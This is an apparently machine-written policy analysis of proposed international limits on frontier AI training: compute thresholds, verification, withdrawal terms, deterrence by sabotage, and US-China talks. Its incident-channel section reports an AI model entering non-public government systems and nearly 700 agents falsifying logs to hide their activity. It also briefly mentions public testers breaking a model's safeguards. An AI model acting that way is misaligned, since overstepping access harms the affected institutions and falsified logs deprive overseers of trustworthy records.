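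Enforcement would begin with diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions and visa bans, along with export controls on countries outside the agreement. If these failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a forbidden project. This wording seems to allow sabotage or military force.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates support starting with two countries and bringing in the European Union soon after.

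Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft would have major drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, everyone would forgo the benefits of better models, and governments would gain new powers to watch researchers and data centres. They argue that an uncontrolled race could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people, which would threaten freedom more.

Another objection is that a short pause might be enough if AI models could do the safety research themselves, as some developers hope. Scher and colleagues answer that early models might not be able to do this research well enough, while models that could might already be dangerous. Their answer is a good reason not to count on a short pause, but it does not show that a halt must last for decades, and the case for a ban that long depends on accepting their view of the risk.

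The draft would restrict training but not the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues warn that once developers have trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments will also have to control its use, which requires more intrusive checks. Governments may already face this problem with cyberattacks because of Anthropic's Mythos.

### Testing only the largest models

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, summarises a much narrower plan by the Strategic Foresight Group. It is limited to four extreme risks:

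- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or on the systems that control nuclear weapons
- help with making biological or chemical weapons
- manipulation of public opinion on a very large scale
- highly autonomous AI that its operators cannot predict or control

The GCSP plan would apply to models that are trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and are also much more capable than earlier ones. Developers would have to test them for these dangers before release and report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters or an autonomous cyberattack that causes harm, within about 72 hours. National authorities would apply their own compatible rules. GCSP describes no international inspectorate and no sanction for a country that ignores the plan.

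In support, GCSP cites a threshold of roughly 10^26 FLOP in South Korea's AI law, a similar threshold in the American federal draft of June 2026, and a tier for advanced models near the same level in a framework from China's standards committee, TC260. The similarity is useful to negotiators, but TC260's framework is only guidance and the American draft did not become law.

GCSP also overstates the agreement on the four risks when it claims that nobody disputes them. American state laws on frontier AI cover mass casualties and very large financial damage, but not manipulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has dismissed concern about existential risk as ideological.

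A threshold this high would also affect the United States and China unequally. Every company that analysts have named as training above 10^26 FLOP is American, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about a seventeenth of that amount. China could therefore sign with little immediate effect on its companies, while most of the restrictions would fall on American ones. MIRI's ceiling would stop new models of this size in both countries.

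### A millionfold range of thresholds

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed other proposals, which set different compute thresholds. Miotti and Wasil proposed regulating models trained with at least 10^21 FLOP, Robert Trager and colleagues 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25. Tolga Bilge proposed reserving training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and banning it above 2.5 × 10^25.

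These thresholds are easier to compare as numbers of H100 chips. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, and the table divides each threshold by that figure.

| Training compute | What would happen at this level | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | Miotti and Wasil: regulation begins | Less than 1 |
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI: approval and monitoring | 3 |
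| 10^23 FLOP | Bilge: joint laboratory only | 32 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Trager and colleagues: regulation begins. MIRI: ban | 320 |
| 10^25 FLOP | PauseAI: regulation begins | 3,200 |
| 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP | Strategic Foresight Group: tests before release | 32,000 to 320,000 |

The highest figure, 10^27 FLOP, is a million times the lowest, 10^21. At the lowest, a regulator would have to supervise anyone who ran a single H100 for a month, including many university laboratories, while at the highest it would deal only with companies that can fill some of the world's largest data centres. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took 38 times as much compute as MIRI would allow, but the Strategic Foresight Group's plan would not cover it.

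The same arithmetic helps to explain MIRI's limit of 16 chips. Sixteen H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, but about five years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size could train a model without the required approval but could hardly train a banned one.

A fixed threshold becomes less strict as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. To keep covering equally capable models after *n* years, a threshold of *T* would have to fall to:

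*T* ÷ 3^*n*

After five years the divisor is 243, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23. If nobody lowered it, developers could stay just below 10^26 and train models that would have taken more than 10^28 FLOP five years earlier. At this rate, four years of progress would make up the hundredfold difference between MIRI's ceiling and the bottom of the Strategic Foresight Group's band.

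Progress is sometimes sudden. Scher and colleagues report that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. Another such invention could make a treaty's threshold obsolete before governments noticed.

One solution is to revise the thresholds regularly. Miotti and Wasil proposed a meeting in Geneva at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggested revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. A threshold could become three times too lenient between yearly reviews, compared with about 20 per cent too lenient if reviews were two months apart. Parties could not ratify a new treaty that often, so they would have to let a technical body change the thresholds. The Conditional Treaty gives this power to the safety institutes.

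Lowering the threshold works only for a time. To keep pace with more efficient training methods, MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below a single chip within three years, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues consider this undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they propose restricting the research that produces those methods. Anyone who accepts a long halt but rejects limits on research would need another way to keep the threshold effective.

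### How inspectors would check compliance

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out how rival states could check rules on AI. They drew on published research and interviews with 18 experts. Their methods are meant for training or use that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, and a full check would combine them in roughly this way:

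1. Companies and governments declare which large groups of AI chips they own and what they have used them for. A declaration of use includes the trained model, the data and the code.
2. Inspectors visit sites and follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, to make sure that nobody is collecting chips in a secret data centre. Satellite images, building plans and suppliers' records can help to find hidden sites.
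3. Inspectors test whether the declared chips did what their owner claims. They can repeat random parts of a training run on separate computers and see whether the results match. They can also measure power use, because chips doing secret work would draw too much power or seem too slow at their declared work.
4. Employees speak to inspectors. Some may report a violation deliberately, while others may reveal one by contradicting their colleagues.
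5. Each country uses its own spies, intercepted communications and cyber intelligence to look for anything the other steps missed.

For step 3, inspectors could also use devices called network taps, which would record samples of the data passing between chips, and compare those samples with the declared work. Security features built into the chips could produce a signed record of which model the chips trained and with what data.

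A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a false account of a training run, but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre. The state will build a secret data centre, so the chance of catching it cheating will be about 30 per cent, and better checks on declared sites would add almost nothing.

Every state with a large stock of chips would have to take part, because any such state could break the rules or rent its chips to a party that wanted to break them. European Union members would therefore have a role in verification even though they have few frontier developers. So would Malaysia, which has many data centres but would not be part of a three-party arrangement.

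Baker and colleagues' methods suit the Strategic Foresight Group's threshold of 10^26 FLOP much better than MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP. A training run at the higher threshold takes tens of thousands of H100s for three months, well within the range they consider. A run at the lower one takes only about 320 H100s over the same period, and inspectors could mistake a violation that small for measurement error. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would be even harder to check. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors have the computing power of 33 H100s, so about 50 of them would exceed that limit.

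MIRI's research ban would rely on the least certain methods of checking compliance. An algorithm needs no special building, so inspectors cannot find it as they would a data centre. Scher and colleagues would therefore use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to watch researchers. They think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a small team working on a better algorithm would be easier to hide than a large training run.

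### What is ready and what needs development

Baker and colleagues divide their methods for checking compliance into six "layers", each of which could in principle cover a whole agreement. Some layers are much closer to ready than others.

| Method | Readiness in July 2025 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Usable with little preparation | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
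| Staff interviews | Usable with little preparation | People may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Already used to check other agreements | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |
| Power meters and other sensors | Needs research, manufacturing and installation | Measurements are imprecise |
| Network taps | Needs research; the best versions need redesigned hardware | Chips may encrypt their data |
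| Security features in chips | Some chips have early versions | Attackers can probably break them |

Interviews, whistleblowing and human intelligence are more likely to reveal violations when AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. Any of them might report a violation, as might the people who build data centres or supply chips. But a government could give secret work to a small group and watch its members closely, which would weaken all three methods at once. AI may also take over more of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could disclose a violation.

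Chip security has a poor record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security component that had a high official rating. If existing chips proved too insecure, governments might have to replace millions of them. Four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External sensors avoid much of this problem because technicians could add them to existing chips, but precise measurements might need one sensor per chip, or millions in total.

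Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical difficulty they identified. But nobody has yet built or tested many of these solutions, and until there is substantial progress, a determined state could probably evade the technical checks. In their list of open problems, they set out the order of the work but don't estimate how many years it would take. Researchers would develop and test the equipment, expert teams would then attack it to find faults, and only then would manufacturers mass-produce it.

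Funding has been small for a project of this size. Baker and colleagues knew of $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices that includes network taps, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related work announced in 2025. Governments could spend far more if they wanted an agreement, but if they signed one soon, they would at first have to rely on employees and spies to check compliance.

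This partly answers McBride and Thierer's claim that nobody could check compliance. Existing methods are probably good enough to check a modest rule that a country could break without much harm to the others. They are too weak for a rule where undetected cheating could give a country a decisive military advantage.

A compute limit would not last indefinitely, even with good verification. Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier as chips improve and training becomes more efficient. They see verification mainly as a way to watch the most advanced models and gain time to prepare defences before others acquire the same abilities. Scher and colleagues want to extend that time with a research ban, because they think some dangers, such as new biological weapons, may remain too hard to defend against.

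### Inspection and secrets

Inspectors need to know which model a company trained and what data and code it used. This is also the information a rival would most like to steal. An American company that opened its files to a Chinese inspector could quickly lose its lead, and China would have the same worry about American inspectors.

One solution is to let inspectors test a model and its data without seeing the files. Both countries would guard a small computing centre whose equipment the inspecting side had supplied. The developer would load its model and data there, the inspectors' software would test both, and only a short result could leave the building. Britain's AI Security Institute has already tried a related technique on a small scale with Anthropic, using security features in the chips to run safety tests confidentially.

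The protection depends on how much information gets out. At two bytes per parameter, the 405 billion parameters in Llama 3.1 fill 810 gigabytes, or about 6.5 trillion bits. A result of "pass" or "fail" reveals at most one bit, so even a million tests would reveal only a tiny fraction of the model. But inspectors can't tell from a "fail" alone what went wrong. A few thousand bytes of explanation would help them investigate, but could also contain a valuable algorithm.

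The tests create a similar conflict. Developers who can read the questions in advance can prepare a model to pass, but those who cannot may suspect that the questions are designed to extract secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could approve the rules of the test without seeing every question. For example, software could let inspectors run the model but not copy its parameters.

Inspection equipment could also conceal spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues recommend simple devices with published designs, which both sides could examine and perhaps develop together. Each side would scan the devices and take apart a random sample to check that they matched the design. Verification equipment would be one of the better subjects for joint safety research between rivals, because neither side would trust a device that the other had designed in secret, and they could work on a power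 meter without sharing an AI model.

Other safety research is harder to share. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone build biological weapons may reveal which steps matter most, and attackers can use a method for breaking a model's safeguards sooner than regulators can. GCSP expects some tests to remain classified while scientists turn others into open international standards. Rival governments could probably share general methods, definitions of incidents and designs for inspection equipment while keeping their most dangerous findings secret.

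An international inspectorate might ease the fear of spying. Baker and colleagues think countries may trust a third party more readily than a direct rival, but an inspectorate would take longer to set up and would lack a great power's intelligence services. MIRI's draft therefore supports independent checks by the United States and China. This would suit Washington and Beijing, but other members would have to rely largely on what the two governments chose to tell them.

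### How a restriction would end

A government is more likely to accept a limit if it knows how the limit could end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how a compute limit like MIRI's could end. He assumed that NATO members and China would sign, a few weaker AI powers would stay out, and no member could switch off another's data centres. A member that broke the agreement would mainly risk its reputation.

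Finke distinguishes between a relaxation condition, which raises the limit when the parties meet it, and a termination condition, which ends the agreement. A good condition should reflect the real risk, and everyone should be able to tell when the parties have met it. These aims conflict. A fixed date is clear but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, while progress in safety research is more relevant but harder to judge.

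He gives the example of a model that developers had trained to resist harmful requests. In about 3,000 hours of testing, no tester broke its safeguards on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people managed it within five days. A treaty that relied on the original test would have raised the limit too soon.

Counting harmful incidents would be simpler, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents deliberately. A lack of incidents under the limit would also be weak evidence of what stronger models might do. MIRI's conditions include a record of solving safety problems over several years and an established expert consensus that the methods work. The parties would still have to decide which experts to trust.

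Finke's solution is to impose the limit first and agree on the conditions for relaxing it later:

1. The agreement lasts five years. In that time, a new organisation proposes conditions that cover uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society.
2. If the parties accept the conditions, these determine when the limit rises.
3. If they do not, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it.
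4. In extraordinary circumstances, a party can leave at any time with four months' notice.

This would give governments time to learn how the limit affects research. But a member that wanted the limit to end would then have a reason to reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members could approve the conditions. This would prevent one country from blocking them, but the great powers would probably insist on belonging to that group.

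The limit could also end abruptly. Without a research ban, training would become about 243 times as efficient in five years at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite. If the parties then raised the limit from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP in one step, developers could train models that would have taken more than 10^28 FLOP when the agreement began. Finke's gradual increases would reduce this danger only if the parties agreed on them before the five years ended.

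Finke bases the four months for withdrawal on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outside country could catch up this way, he would not include a right to withdraw. Wider membership would therefore make an agreement harder to leave as well as harder to avoid.

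The four-month notice period favours the country that is leaving and gives the others little time. The departing country would keep its chips and data centres, and it could collect data and plan a training run before the notice expired. With 100,000 H100s, it could then pass MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and reach 10^26 FLOP in a month. China had about twenty times that much computing power at the end of 2025, though many companies owned it.

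The remaining members could impose sanctions, stop selling chips to the country that had left, or resume large training runs themselves. They might also disagree about whether the country had a right to leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise that withdrawal. Finke leaves open how an AI agreement should handle such a dispute. Under MIRI's draft, members could act against forbidden AI projects in states outside the agreement, so even a lawful withdrawal might not protect a country.

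Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give the other members much more time to respond to a violation. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to train superintelligence. Their agreement would leave the chips in place so that people could keep using existing models, which means members would have to detect a violation and respond within weeks or months.

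## Confidence between the great powers

Inspectors cannot remove all doubt, so a government that signs a limit on frontier AI still has to judge whether its rivals will keep it. "Confidence" here means how likely a government thinks the other parties are to keep a rule if it keeps the rule itself. Officials also use the word for a different belief, that their country is ahead in technology. A confidence-building measure is a limited step, such as a hotline or notice of incidents, that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without restricting its programme.

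A government can have one of these without the others. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks President Trump's belief in an American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve AI talks with China, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump could be right about the lead and still doubt that China would keep an agreement. A hotline can be useful even to governments that expect each other to cheat.

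### How much confidence restraint requires

A simple example makes the relation between confidence and restraint more precise. Two countries each decide whether to restrain their frontier developers or race. The table gives illustrative values of each outcome for one of them.

| | The other country restrains | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | *T* | 2 |

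If the government has confidence *p* that the other will restrain, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth *Tp* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is at least as good as racing when

*p* ≥ (2 − 0) ÷ ((2 − 0) + (4 − *T*))

The government loses 2 − 0 if it restrains itself while the other government races, and gains 4 − *T* if it keeps a rule that the other also keeps.

With *T* = 3, the required confidence is 0.67. Both governments prefer joint restraint and race only because they fear that the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance game, which reassurance can solve. With *T* = 5, the formula gives 2, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the government would race even if it were certain of the other's restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which summits and hotlines cannot produce restraint because more trust would not change the decision.

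Many disputes about AI treaties stem from disagreement about the value of *T*. Someone who expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage will put *T* above 4. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the ban on large training runs, think the winner would lose control of its own model, so for them *T* is very low. At *T* = 0, the required confidence falls to 0.33.

Penalties can lower a high *T*. Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a country that races alone, and the other party then imposes a penalty worth 3. If racing alone was worth 5, it is now worth 5 − 3*d* on average.

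| Value of racing alone | Chance of detection | Value after the expected penalty | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No penalty | 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | No penalty | 5 | Out of reach |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.54 |

No level of confidence is enough unless the chance of detection is better than one in three. Above that threshold, better detection lowers the confidence a government needs and also gives it reason for more confidence, because its rival faces the same penalty. This depends on the penalty being large enough to hurt, and a country that has already passed up American chips to build its own industry may not count losing them as a penalty worth 3.

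If a third country joins and restraint is worth 4 only when all three exercise it, a government needs confidence of 0.80 that both of the others will comply. If it has confidence of 0.9 in each and treats their decisions as independent, its confidence in both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which just meets the requirement. With 0.85 in each, the product is 0.72 and the arrangement fails.

Multiplying the confidence in each member's compliance counts against a larger group only if every member could do serious harm by racing. A European breach would harm the United States or China much less than a breach by the other, because European developers have so little computing power. European control of chipmaking machines could also increase the penalty for cheating. And members' decisions about whether to comply are unlikely to be independent. If Chinese compliance made European compliance more likely, joint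 confidence would be between 0.81 and 0.9.

### Why a technological lead cuts both ways

A country with a comfortable lead can restrain itself alone for a while without falling behind. In the example, that might raise the value of restraining alone from 0 to 1. With *T* = 3, the required confidence would then drop from 0.67 to 0.50. But the leader is also more likely to win outright if it races while its rival holds back. If this raises *T* from 3 to 3.5, the required confidence returns to 0.67. If *T* rises to 4 or more, only a penalty can make restraint the better choice.

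The country that is behind has a different worry, that an agreement freezing both programmes would keep it behind. If China valued joint restraint at 3 instead of 4 for this reason, and *T* was 3, it would need to be certain of American compliance.

Trump told CBS News in November 2026 that "I don't mind guardrails", but he did not want to put the United States in "a deep second position" (Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety*, 2026). Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks together while the United States keeps its advantage (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). China has little reason to like that arrangement if it believes it can still catch up. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who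 used to work at the National Security Council, thinks China is close enough to believe it can, according to VOA.

Outsiders disagree about how the US lead in AI has affected Washington's willingness to talk so far. Chan thinks that a sense of superiority made Trump willing to talk. Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). Chan's account fits Trump's public statements better, though a president who feared losing the lead would be unlikely to say so.

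### Formal models of an AI race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied the same pressures in *Racing to the Precipice*, a model they first circulated in 2013. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The model also includes enmity between teams, on a scale from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

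When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's choice of safety depends on its lead. Take enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3:

1. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's.
2. If the leader chooses 0.3, the runner-up cannot do this, because safety cannot fall below 0.
3. If the leader chooses anything higher, the runner-up can win by taking more risk, and with enmity of 1 it will.
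4. The leader therefore stops at 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

With a lead of 0.8, the chance of disaster would be only 20 per cent. Lower enmity also reduces the danger. With enmity at 0.5, the runner-up would rather lose to a fairly safe leader than win with a dangerous model, so a leader 0.3 ahead could raise its safety to 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can make the race more dangerous. They were surprised to find that the danger also grew as teams knew more about capabilities.

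Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager revised this last result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In the earlier model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. In theirs, a small advantage only makes winning more likely. They found that races are usually more dangerous when small advantages are more decisive. They also found that information can reduce or increase risk, because a leader that learns its rival is far behind can be more cautious, while two rivals that learn they are close have reason to take more risks.

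This matters for AI because estimates of China's lag range from about four to ten months, which governments could see as either a close race or a comfortable lead. Disclosing the capability of a country's best model to a rival could therefore make a race worse. The same danger does not arise from showing that the country has kept a rule, and the confidential checks that Baker and colleagues describe are meant to reveal compliance without revealing capability. Whether an agreement would hold cannot be determined from the models, because the teams in them choose their own level of safety and have no treaty, inspectors or penalties.

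### Sabotage as a substitute for trust

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states could do largely without trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI and later became Meta's chief AI officer. The paper argues that a state would not tolerate a rival's bid for superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it succeeded, and everyone could suffer if it lost control of the model. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and since each state knows this, none should attempt one.

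Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think it already describes the position of the great powers. The means of sabotage form a ladder:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Hackers or insiders covertly damage training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
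4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centres.

To keep deterrence stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states make the escalation ladder clear to one another in advance and build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Besides deterrence, it recommends keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and building up American chip manufacturing.

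The payoff example shows how the chance of successful sabotage changes the confidence needed for restraint. Assume again that *T* = 5 and there is no treaty penalty, but that the restrained country successfully sabotages a lone racer with probability *q*. Success leaves the racer with 1 and the restrained country with 2, and failure leaves them with 5 and 0 as before. The required confidence becomes (2 − 2*q*) ÷ (1 + 2*q*). If sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, confidence of only 0.15 is enough, so the threat almost removes the need for trust. At 50 per cent the requirement is 0.50, and at 30 per cent it is 0.88. Below 25 per cent, restraint is the worse choice at any level of confidence. These figures leave out the cost of the sabotage and the risk of war, both of which make it less attractive.

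Critics have mostly questioned whether sabotage would work reliably. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that a state could tell when a rival was close enough to superintelligence to justify an attack. Better algorithms are not visible in the way large data centres are. A state that misjudged the moment would attack without good reason or too late. Peter Wildeford's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) raises similar doubts.

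The comparison with nuclear weapons is also doubtful, and *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, questions it. A nuclear power can wait until someone attacks it and then retaliate, but a state that relies on MAIM has to strike first, based on its spies' reports, against a country that has not attacked anyone and may have nuclear weapons. The rival may reasonably doubt that the state would strike.

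Successful sabotage may also gain little time. A country with spare chips could replace a destroyed site in as little as four months. It could also spread its training over several sites or put them underground. Sabotage does not affect models that a developer has already published.

Later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that deterrence does not require perfect knowledge of a rival's programme. This seems right, since in the example, sabotage that works half the time still lowers the required confidence a good deal. But their argument leaves the credibility of the threat in doubt. The threat also makes inspection harder, because a government that expects sabotage has reason to hide its data centres and watch its scientists. Such a government may also mistake an ordinary accident for an attack. Under MAIM, restraint therefore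 depends less on trust and more on reliable communication.

### US-China talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on technology. The two governments issued no joint statement.

At their meeting in Lima that November, Biden and Xi reached a more specific agreement, in which both governments affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Sullivan 2026, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, calls this the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on the dangers of AI to national security.

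Trump and Xi's meeting in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 was mainly about trade. Trump lowered overall tariffs on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent, and China promised to resume buying American soybeans and keep exporting rare earths, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Chine : Washington met en garde ses entreprises contre des risques « accrus »* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) went further, stating that China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its existing and proposed export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals.

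The truce has since become a small test of whether each government believes the other's promises. Washington says China has not kept its promise to ease rare earth supplies, while China has extended its suspension of some export restrictions until January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia (2026), citing the Financial Times. A dispute over promises about what happens inside a data centre would be harder to settle than this one, which concerns shipments that customs officers can count.

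AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the two leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Four days after the visit, China's foreign ministry said the two governments had also agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) noted that both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology. Siddiqui and colleagues had recommended talks on this subject after comparing the two countries' documents.

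The Washington summit of 24 September 2026 produced the firmest commitments so far. Both governments announced an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", a channel for incidents and a further exchange in November. They disagreed only about the name. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry, however, announced a "China-US AI Dialogue". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

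It is harder to establish what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The White House had not yet published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared after the meeting.

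American officials made two larger claims the following day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", although he had told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

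| Meeting | Confirmed by both governments | Claimed by one government |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks on AI took place | Each side's complaints about the other |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Busan, October 2025 | A trade truce | United States: China would effectively end its rare earth controls |
| Beijing, May 2026 | An official dialogue on AI, which Washington confirmed in September | |
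| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue, an incident channel and a November exchange | United States: both would use the term "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | | China: more coordination to keep AI under human control. United States: human involvement in military decisions, and joint guardrails |

### The claim about military decisions

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions Bessent's agreement. Volny's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems.

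Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways in the same interview, which AsiaOne quotes. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". An air-defence system that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. He also did not explain what counts as involvement, which could mean that an officer approves a whole operation in advance or confirms every strike.

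The 2024 nuclear statement gives better grounds for confidence because both governments endorsed the same text, and it concerns one decision that very few people can make. Bessent's version would cover far more military uses of AI, but without a common text, an American commander cannot know which Chinese systems it rules out. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

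The leaders did make one written promise about weapons at Shenzhen, jointly with President Vladimir Putin of Russia. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. So a general dislike of written statements probably does not explain why there was no text on military AI. A simpler explanation is that the two sides had not agreed on the details.

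### What the incident channel still lacks

The channel is a confidence-building measure in the strict sense, because it aims to prevent misunderstanding without restricting either country's AI programme. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche imagined one country's AI agents getting into the other's sensitive infrastructure. He could not see how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking.

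Such an incident is quite possible. OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during an internal exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In the Hugging Face breach, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models falsified logs to try to hide their activity. A company in that position may not know for some time what has happened, and its government will find out even later.

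By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, described to VOA how the governments might fill these gaps:

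1. Each country requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents.
2. The governments agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.
3. Technical staff run the channel, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions.

The United States has not completed the first of these steps, because no federal law requires such reports and California's usual fifteen-day deadline is too slow for a hotline. China's rules do not cover models that a company keeps in-house, and both OpenAI incidents happened during internal tests or exercises.

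Setting the threshold is difficult because incidents vary. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a stock market crash. Chan would start with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. She thinks both leaders should be told quickly if either kind affected systems that control nuclear weapons.

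With a low threshold, each side would use the channel regularly and could learn how the other responds. But every report would also give a rival information about what the sender's models can do and where its defences failed. Triolo thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

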